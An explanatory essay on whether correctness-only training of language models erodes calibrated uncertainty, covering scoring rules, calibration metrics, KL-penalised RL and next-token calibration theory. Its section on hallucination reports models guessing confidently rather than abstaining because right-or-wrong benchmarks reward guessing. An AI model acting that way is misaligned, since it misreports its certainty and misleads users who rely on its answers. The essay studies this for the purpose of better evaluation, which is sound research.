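# Does training language models for accurate answers stop them learning calibrated uncertainty?

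## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often ask these models about quantities, such as the cost of a repair, the size of a harvest or next year's inflation. A useful reply gives a best estimate and some indication of how far off it may be. But developers often train and grade models only on whether the estimate is right or close. Some researchers argue that this training cannot teach a model how uncertain it should be. A stronger version of the argument is that the training makes models overconfident.

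### One question, two answers

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) assembled 1,000 forecasting questions from news articles for *QuantSightBench*. One asks for the annual silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces, and the true value is 117.6. Suppose a model answers 118, an excellent estimate that is off by a third of one per cent. If asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, the same model might reply 117.8 to 118.2, which excludes 117.6.

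One miss proves little, because a forecaster with calibrated 90% intervals still misses one time in ten. Miscalibration shows up over many questions. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, which would be superb forecasting, and every interval reaches 0.17% to either side, as this one does, then about 13% of the intervals contain the true value. Calibrated 90% intervals would have to reach about 1.6% to either side, or roughly 116 to 120 for silver. The best estimate is 118 in both cases, so a grader who looks only at that number gives both the same mark.

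The bare 118 is a point prediction, a single number with no indication of how far off it may be. An honest interval is based on a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster assigns to all the possible answers. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain how to judge such distributions in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is agreement between the forecast probabilities and how often the outcomes occur, so assessing it requires the outcomes as well as the forecasts. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, which depends only on the forecasts. The three authors recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

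They illustrate this with two weather forecasters. Each day the state of the atmosphere is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, and the day's outcome varies around that number, also with variance 1. An expert who can see the atmosphere forecasts a bell curve centred on that day's number. A colleague who knows only the climate issues the same forecast every day, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both are well calibrated, since their 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the colleague knows less, so the colleague's intervals are 4.7 units wide and the expert's are 3.3.

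For intervals, the usual test of calibration is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside. Coverage alone is easy to game, since, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses. They therefore also use the Winkler score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for any miss. At the 90% level the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the interval. In plain units, the interval 117.8 to 118.2 scores 0.4 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.4, while 116 to 120 scores 4.0, and lower is better. (Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms first, so that questions about billions do not swamp questions about dozens.)

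The Winkler score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is also a proper scoring rule, and it scores a whole distribution over numbers. For every possible threshold, it takes the difference between the forecast probability of a result below the threshold and what happened (1 if the result was below, 0 if not), squares it, and adds up the squares.

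### Ten answers, scored three ways

Many questions have answers that are simply right or wrong, and there a model's uncertainty about its answer comes down to one number, its confidence that the answer is right. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 of them should be right. That illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who measured departures from it with the expected calibration error (ECE). The recipe sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

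$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers and $n$ is the total number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't require grouping the answers.

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four right, and gives the other five with 60% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.25, which averages to a Brier score of 0.225 per answer.

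A further property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers give 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

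The table scores the same ten answers again under two other sets of confidences.

| Confidence in the first five (4 right) | Confidence in the other five (2 right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The model that gives every answer 60% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. The model in the bottom row is also perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is still 0.20. The Brier score has three components, which *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as miscalibration, resolution (a close relative of discrimination) and the irreducible uncertainty in the data. ECE measures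 only the first. Resolution is subtracted from the other two, so the top row's Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

### Where to read a model's uncertainty

These measures need a confidence to work on, and a language model offers it in three places.

One measure of a model's confidence is its token probabilities. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Confidence in an answer can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or by taking their geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out the weakness of this measure, which is that it mixes uncertainty about the claim with uncertainty about the wording. A model may be sure of a fact but give each phrasing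 a low probability because it could phrase the fact in twenty ways.

Another measure of confidence is sample spread, which is how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) computes confidence as the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, so an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples has a confidence of 0.6. When the answer is a quantity, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the samples form a 90% interval.

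Uncertainty can also appear as stated confidence, a probability or interval that the model writes in its reply. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), for example, the model is asked for a best value and both ends of a 95% interval at once. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, add two more places to look for it. These are hedging words such as "probably", which a second model has to turn into a number, and the network's internal activations, which most outsiders cannot inspect.

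The three can disagree about the same model. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave order-of-magnitude puzzles to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its stated 90% intervals covered 63% of the true values, while intervals built from its token probabilities covered 85%. Results also depend on how the token probabilities are read. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read the token probabilities. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. Across five models and four sets of questions, this change reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations.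 The statement "the model is overconfident" is therefore incomplete without details of which measure of confidence was used and how it was obtained.

Confidence in one's own answer also differs from the ability to sample from a requested distribution. A model that simulates a fair die should produce each face a sixth of the time, but no face is the correct answer, so there is nothing to be confident about. Models are bad at this kind of sampling. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for single random numbers from 15 named distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, and 10 of the 11 failed the statistical test on every distribution. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), models can describe the target probabilities and still give heavily biased results when told to flip the coin. Such failures are poor evidence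 about whether a model knows how sure to be of the silver deficit. They are a reason to be careful when using the variation among a model's sampled answers to measure its confidence, because a model might in some sense hold 60–40 odds between two answers and still give the likelier one ten times out of ten.

### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a language model in stages, and "training for accurate answers" describes some of them much better than others.

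Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, without checking whether the passage is true. This affects the whole distribution, because raising the probability of one token leaves less for the others.

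Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model on them with the same logarithmic score, commonly counting only the tokens of the response. The model now learns to reproduce the wording of the chosen responses, so if they contain single confident answers, it learns to give such answers.

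In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then generates responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An ordinary reward model gives one number for each pair of prompt and response, without indicating how uncertain that number is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tries to fix this by having the reward model predict a range. The score measures approval, so a well-judged "I am about 60% sure" scores well only if the raters like such statements.

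Correctness-only reinforcement learning, which the literature calls RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), replaces the raters with a checker. The model works through a problem, and the checker compares its final answer with the known one, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is a quantity, the reward can instead decrease as the answer gets further from the known value. The simplest reward in *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) is the negative absolute error, so an answer of 118 to the silver question would receive −0.4. Both kinds of reward are pointwise, meaning that the score for a sampled answer doesn't depend on the other samples or on the interval the model would have given.

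Pointwise rewards are well suited to training a model to choose and apply the right rule or calculation, so that its central answer is right. We can call this skill "formula accuracy", though the term is not established. In one of their puzzles, Epstein and colleagues used the force, in newtons, on a tennis ball served at 120 mph, with 10³ as the answer. The force is the ball's mass times its speed, divided by the contact time. For a 58-gram ball and a contact time of five thousandths of a second, that is about 620 newtons, and the nearest power of ten is 1,000. But a contact time of four thousandths gives 780 newtons, and six thousandths gives 520. An honest interval for the force therefore depends on how well the model can estimate the contact time, which checking only the final figure does not measure.

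### Three readings of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that a point objective, which scores a single predicted value, does not score the spread of the model's predictive distribution. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) makes this claim for squared error, saying that it gives a model no incentive to represent predictive uncertainty. The claim is about a scoring formula, so it can be settled mathematically. It does not imply that models end up badly calibrated, because an objective that does not score spread may leave it as it was after earlier training.

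On a stronger reading, the objective itself narrows the spread of the model's probabilities, leaving it more certain than its gain in accuracy justifies. Showing this requires measuring a model before and after the training. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites work in which calibration gets worse after reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues raised a similar worry before chatbots, in a study of image classifiers. Late in training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, and they concluded that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". But a point objective cannot have caused the damage in that case, because the networks were trained on the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, and Guo and colleagues attributed the damage to overfitting.

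The strongest version of the claim is that training on single answers leaves a deficit that later training cannot repair. Testing this requires an attempt at repair; evidence of narrowing is not enough. Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems and found it still moderately calibrated on kinds of problem it had not trained on, but that model had never been through correctness-only reinforcement learning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that had already had post-training. A short course of fine-tuning on random-number requests cut their sampling errors by a median factor of two to four, even on families of distributions absent from the training, though some models lost arithmetic ability. This shows that later training can repair random sampling, but a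 separate experiment is needed to test whether a model's confidence in its own answers is as easy to restore.

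## Why rewarding a single answer leaves out the spread

Statisticians had mostly settled the weakest version of the claim before chatbots existed. A score for point predictions depends only on the forecaster's answer and the true value. A forecaster who knows the scoring formula can work out which answer has the best expected score under their predictive distribution. For the most common formulas, that answer is some kind of centre of the distribution, and distributions of very different widths can share the same centre.

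### Which answer each score favours

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best answer depends on how answers are scored. Squared error favours the mean, absolute error favours the median (the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below), and right-or-wrong scoring favours the most likely answer. If the quantity is continuous, right-or-wrong scoring has to allow some tolerance, and the best answer is then the midpoint of the window of that size most likely to contain the outcome.

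Suppose a repair will cost $100 with probability 0.4, $200 with probability 0.3 and $600 with probability 0.3. The best single answer is $100 under right-or-wrong scoring, $200 under absolute error and $280 under squared error. All three answers follow from the same probabilities, and a customer who hears only one of them learns nothing about the 30% chance of a $600 bill.

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how much the choice of score matters. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. A statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because the prices are so skewed that the median is less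 than half the mean. Forecasting the median instead lowers the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should specify either the score or the feature they want, such as the mean. People who ask a language model for its "best estimate" usually don't specify either one.

The same reasoning shows why the answer leaves out the spread. For the silver deficit in the previous section, suppose one forecaster thinks 116 and 120 are equally likely, while another thinks the same of 98 and 138. Under squared error, both should answer 118. If their beliefs are right, the first forecaster's expected loss is 4 and the second's is 400, but neither can do better by changing the answer. Someone who collected the errors afterwards could estimate their typical size, but the score gives the forecasters no incentive to do so.

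A proper scoring rule can still ignore the spread. Gneiting proves that a point score becomes a proper scoring rule for whole distributions if the grader extracts the relevant feature, such as the mean, and scores that. The honest distribution then has the best expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same mean. Under a *strictly* proper rule, such as the logarithmic score or CRPS, only the honest distribution has the best expected score.

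No score can reward a forecaster for accurately reporting the width alone if the width is measured by the variance, although a score can elicit the mean and variance together (*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2023). A score can elicit a feature by itself only if, whenever two distributions have the same value of that feature, every mixture of them has that value too. Gneiting credits this condition to the economist Kent Osband. The variance fails it. A forecaster certain of 116 and a forecaster certain of 120 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of their forecasts has a variance of 4.

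Percentiles meet the requirement. A score for the 5th percentile gives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the answer is too high and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too low, so the forecaster does best with a number that the outcome falls below only 5% of the time. Adding the mirror-image score for the 95th percentile and multiplying the sum by 20 gives the Winkler score for 90% intervals. A point objective therefore leaves out the spread because it elicits only one central number, and two appropriately scored numbers are enough to elicit an interval.

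### A model that samples its answers

A language model usually draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, so the spread of its answers over repeated samples could show uncertainty that the model never states. Pointwise rewards, which score each answer on its own, discourage that spread.

Let $A$ be the sampled answer and $Y$ the true value. Once the question is fixed, the model's random draw is independent of the outcome. The expected square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and the variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Applying both facts to $A - Y$ gives

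$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-Y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2$$

The middle term is the uncertainty in the outcome, which the model's answer cannot affect. The last term disappears when the model's answers are centred in the right place. The variance of the samples adds to the penalty without any benefit, and it reaches zero only if the model gives the same answer every time.

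Suppose the silver deficit has a mean of 118 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that always answers 118 has an expected squared error of 1.44. If the model instead samples its answers from the outcome's true distribution, the expected squared error doubles to 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88.

The result extends beyond squared error. Under any pointwise reward, a sampling model's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its individual answers, and an average can't exceed its largest member. The exception is a tie. If a maths problem has two valid solutions and the checker accepts both, any mixture of the two earns full marks, so the reward neither requires variety nor penalises it. (CRPS escapes the argument when a trainer applies it to a set of samples, because it gives credit for the differences among them.)

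Right-or-wrong rewards work the same way. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers to a question is true, and the evidence supports A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. In training terms, A would be right on 60 of 100 questions that look alike to the model. If it answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

A model that samples answers in proportion to the evidence answers A with probability $p = 0.6$ and earns an expected reward of 0.52, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. The expected reward keeps rising with $p$ until $p = 1$.

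Confidence can be measured as the share of samples that give the same answer. The model that samples answers in proportion to their probability is calibrated, since it gives A 60% of the time and A is right 60% of the time. The model that always says A appears 100% confident but is right 60% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. In this example, the miscalibrated model's average reward is eight percentage points higher.

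The example assumes that the model's uncertainty doesn't change. If training also teaches the model to tell the A questions from the B questions, it can answer each kind correctly, and samples that always agree wouldn't be a sign of overconfidence. So a fall in sample spread shows overconfidence only if it is larger than the gain in accuracy justifies.

A developer who watches only the reward will miss the difference. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning for language models as "mode collapse", in which a model's outputs concentrate on a small part of what it could produce. The reward improves, and each output still looks good by itself. The problem appears only in measurements across many outputs, such as diversity or robustness to rephrased prompts. In the two-answer example, the developer would see the score rise from 52% to 60% and reasonably call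 it progress.

### Stated confidence is a separate matter

In the silver example, a checker that reads only the 118 gives the same reward whatever interval comes with it. The reward pushes the samples together without favoring any width for the stated interval, so none of this shows that a model will state intervals that are too narrow.

A model could even answer A every time and correctly state that A is 60% likely. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated even though its samples had no spread.

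An interval that the reward doesn't determine can still change during training. The same weights produce the answer and the interval, so an update that improves one may also change the other, in a direction that can't be predicted from the reward formula. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring replies more likely, including any intervals in them. If the interval comes after the answer, the effects of these updates on the interval cancel on average, because the reply would have earned the same reward with a different interval, but a limited number of samples can still leave some random drift. If the model states its confidence before answering, that statement may affect which answer follows, so the reward has some influence on the stated confidence. Reliably training the model to state the right confidence requires a reward that scores the confidence too.

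### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The obvious objection is that real training rarely pursues reward alone. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighting each answer by its new probability. Training then maximises

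$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is its new probability, $R(y)$ is its expected reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Therefore

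$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The optimum is the starting distribution shifted towards answers with higher rewards. In the two-answer example, a calibrated starting model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are also their expected rewards. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}$, or about 11. The new probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08.

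| Penalty weight | Probability of answering A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0.60 |

So the objection shows that pointwise rewards don't have to eliminate all spread. They still narrow it, since A is right only 60% of the time but gets more than 60% of the samples in every row of the table.

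*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim for the penalty, offering a proof that it prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the penalised optimum does too. But this guarantees very little. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the probability of B in this example is less than two in a billion, which satisfies the theorem but is too small to notice in practice.

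The penalty also pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities whether or not they are accurate. If the starting model had given A a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supported only 0.6, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise it to 0.985, even further from calibration. How much the penalty protects calibration therefore depends on how well calibrated the model was after next-token training.

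The penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) combines theory with experiments on planning tasks, in which models trained with different penalty strengths start from the same base model. Without the penalty, responses kept getting less diverse during training. With it, the models kept some diversity but were less accurate on the training tasks. The paper concludes that the diversity is worth the lost accuracy when the base model is already capable, but that the penalty can hinder learning when the base model is weak. A developer judged on accuracy therefore has a reason to make the penalty small.

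Another remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more answers. In the two-answer example, a bonus with weight 0.1 and no other restraint leads to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 wherever the model started, which is still too narrow. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work that found such bonuses insufficient once a model becomes confident in an inferior solution. It also describes collapse as pervasive in practice, even though its theory is well understood.

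### When guessing beats "I don't know"

The models in these examples always answer, but they could also decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages declining too. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The differences between the answers showed that the model was unsure, but no single answer gave any sign of it.

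If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is 1/365, while declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. It also holds for models that can search the web, whenever the search leaves them unsure.

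Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard despite giving 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing false claims.

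They propose that each question come with a confidence threshold, $t$, and a penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. On the imaginary leaderboard, the cautious model keeps its 70 points and the guesser drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

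Several standardised exams have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that the instructions should state the confidence threshold, and that established benchmarks should adopt this approach instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. If the penalty is stated, the same model can do well at every threshold because it doesn't have to guess how cautious the grader wants it to be. A grader can also vary the threshold to learn more about the model's confidence. If the model answers at 0.5 but declines at 0.75, its confidence should lie between the two.

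The argument about abstention is sound, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, gave a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and a published summary of it claims that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration. The proof doesn't establish that. A student who fills in every blank on an exam may still know which answers were guesses, and a model that always guesses could likewise retain accurate probabilities, though whether it does has to be measured.

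Grading a model is also different from training it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but argues that they set the wrong incentives. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, grading and training coincide because the grade is the reward. Elsewhere, evaluations influence training indirectly, because developers want their models to rank well.

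Georgia Tech announced a version of the work for *Nature*, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, whose title more directly blames accuracy-based evaluation. A favourable commentary from the United Nations University argues that the proposal would reward appropriate uncertainty and that existing benchmarks could adopt it immediately. That seems optimistic, since Kalai and colleagues themselves call the problem partly social because the people who run influential leaderboards would have to agree to the change. They also concede that any particular threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

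The proposal has a more basic limit when it comes to spread, because it changes when a model should answer but not which answer is best. At a threshold of 0.5, always answering A in the earlier example earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, while sampling in proportion to the evidence earns 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors alike, regardless of size. If the true silver deficit is 117.6 million ounces, an answer of 118 million is as wrong as an answer of 500 million. A grader could count anything within 2 million ounces as right, but the model's decision to answer would then show only that its confidence of being that close exceeds the threshold, and the user still wouldn't get an interval.

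## Why next-token training is a different case

The argument about pointwise rewards doesn't apply to pretraining, even though each passage has only one actual next word. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which depends on the model's probabilities and is strictly proper. When its sign is flipped so that lower is better, this score is called the log loss, or cross-entropy.

### What the log loss rewards

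Suppose "rain" follows a certain opening in 70% of the passages that contain it, and "snow" follows in the other 30%. If a model gives "rain" a probability of $q$ and "snow" the rest, its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

A 70–30 prediction has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61. A 99–1 prediction has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605 = 1.39. The expected loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The table compares the log loss with the reward that words sampled from the same predictions would get if they were scored only as right or wrong.

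| Probability given to "rain" | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Chance that a sampled word is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The right-or-wrong reward favours the 99–1 model, which has the worst log loss of the four. Its loss is tiny on the "rain" passages but 4.6 on each "snow" passage.

Each passage continues with either "rain" or "snow", so no single passage shows the 70–30 split. The model learns the proportions because it has to use the same probabilities for all the passages it can't tell apart. Training data with only one answer per question can therefore still teach a model how likely each answer is, provided training scores the model's probabilities.

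The log loss does have a weakness with quantities, because it gives no credit for being close. If the next token is 118, any probability the model put on 117 helps its score no more than probability it put on 500. The model still gets the best expected score by giving its honest probabilities, but it has to learn from the text, not from the form of the loss, that neighbouring numbers should have similar probabilities.

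### When a low loss implies calibration

A real network never matches the true distribution of text exactly, so a guarantee that applies only at the best possible score isn't enough. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) looked for a weaker condition that real models might meet.

They first show that minimising a proper loss can fail to produce calibration. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular programming library, claims that logistic regression gives well-calibrated probabilities because it minimises log loss. In their counterexample, cases with a measurement below −1 are always negative, cases above 1 are always positive, and cases in between are equally likely to be either. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which can't follow the two abrupt steps in the true probability. The best-fitting curve gives a case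 at 0.9 a probability of about 79%, but only half of such cases are positive.

Replacing 79% with 50% in this example would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't make that change by itself. Błasiok and colleagues show more generally that, under a strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting its probabilities would lower its expected loss. The rule can use only the forecast probability.

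If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, changing every 70% to 60% lowers the expected log loss on those events from 0.696 to 0.673. The same kind of relabelling would improve any miscalibrated forecaster. If the events do happen 70% of the time, 70% is already the best number for them. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated while still far from the truth overall, as long as no such relabelling would lower its loss.

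Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect forecasters of yes-or-no outcomes. For squared error, let $G$ be the most that any smooth adjustment could cut the expected loss, and let $C$ be a calibration error that avoids sorting forecasts into groups. Then

$$C^2 \le G \le 2C$$

For example, if no smooth adjustment to the predictions reduces the loss by more than 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.1. A similar bound holds for the log loss.

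Błasiok and colleagues give a less rigorous reason for expecting large networks to meet the condition. A few extra layers are enough to apply a smooth adjustment to a network's output, so if such an adjustment would noticeably reduce the loss, training has probably already made it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about rescaling a pretrained model's probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues describe one form of their argument, about the training algorithm, as speculative.

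The condition applies to the loss on new data, which helps explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that developers of image classifiers care about classification errors and often keep training while the loss on new images rises. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. If so, judging the classifiers by accuracy contributed to their overconfidence by affecting when developers stopped training, even though the training loss was proper.

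### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated next-token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in an answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, older programs that predicted each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level, but they mostly produce gibberish. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions.

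Nakkiran and colleagues try to explain how training on tokens could produce semantic calibration. They sample many answers to a question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group.

The log loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so next-token training also trains the model on the loss for whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind can lower this loss. One such adjustment is to make every answer in the largest group less likely whenever that group has 70% of the probability.

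However, a model writes one token at a time. To make every answer that says Paris less likely, it has to start by changing the probabilities of the first token. Training can easily find this adjustment only if the network can predict, before it starts answering, how often it will say Paris, though it doesn't have to predict whether Paris is correct.

This gives predictions about which models and prompts should keep calibration:

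- Pretrained models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence.
- Supervised fine-tuning should be able to preserve calibration, because it also uses the log loss.
- After reinforcement learning or other training on preferences, there is no longer a reason to expect calibration, although the theory doesn't rule it out.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a pretrained model, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

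Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism on five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, using grade-school maths problems. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The add-on did worst on step-by-step reasoning and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor there too.

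The pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different one, so the model's confidence was well below its accuracy. A pretrained model that answers directly and a post-trained model that reasons first differ in both training and reasoning, so the difference in their calibration can't all be attributed to the reward.

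The mechanism is still partly a conjecture. The equivalence between calibration and the lack of a useful adjustment has been fully proved, but the claim that pretraining finds every easy adjustment has only partial theoretical support. The theory covers only the model's confidence in its most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because training would have to find too many adjustments. This is a serious gap for numerical estimates, since a 90% interval depends on the unlikely values at both ends. The theory also doesn't cover the confidence that a model states in words.

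### Text frequencies and the world

Even a model with a perfect log loss would only have probabilities that match the text. For trivia questions, the text differs little from the truth because most written answers are right. The difference is larger for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where Nakkiran and colleagues say miscalibration would be consistent with their theory. People also tend to leave out the obvious when they write. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, though most people would expect a banana to be yellow.

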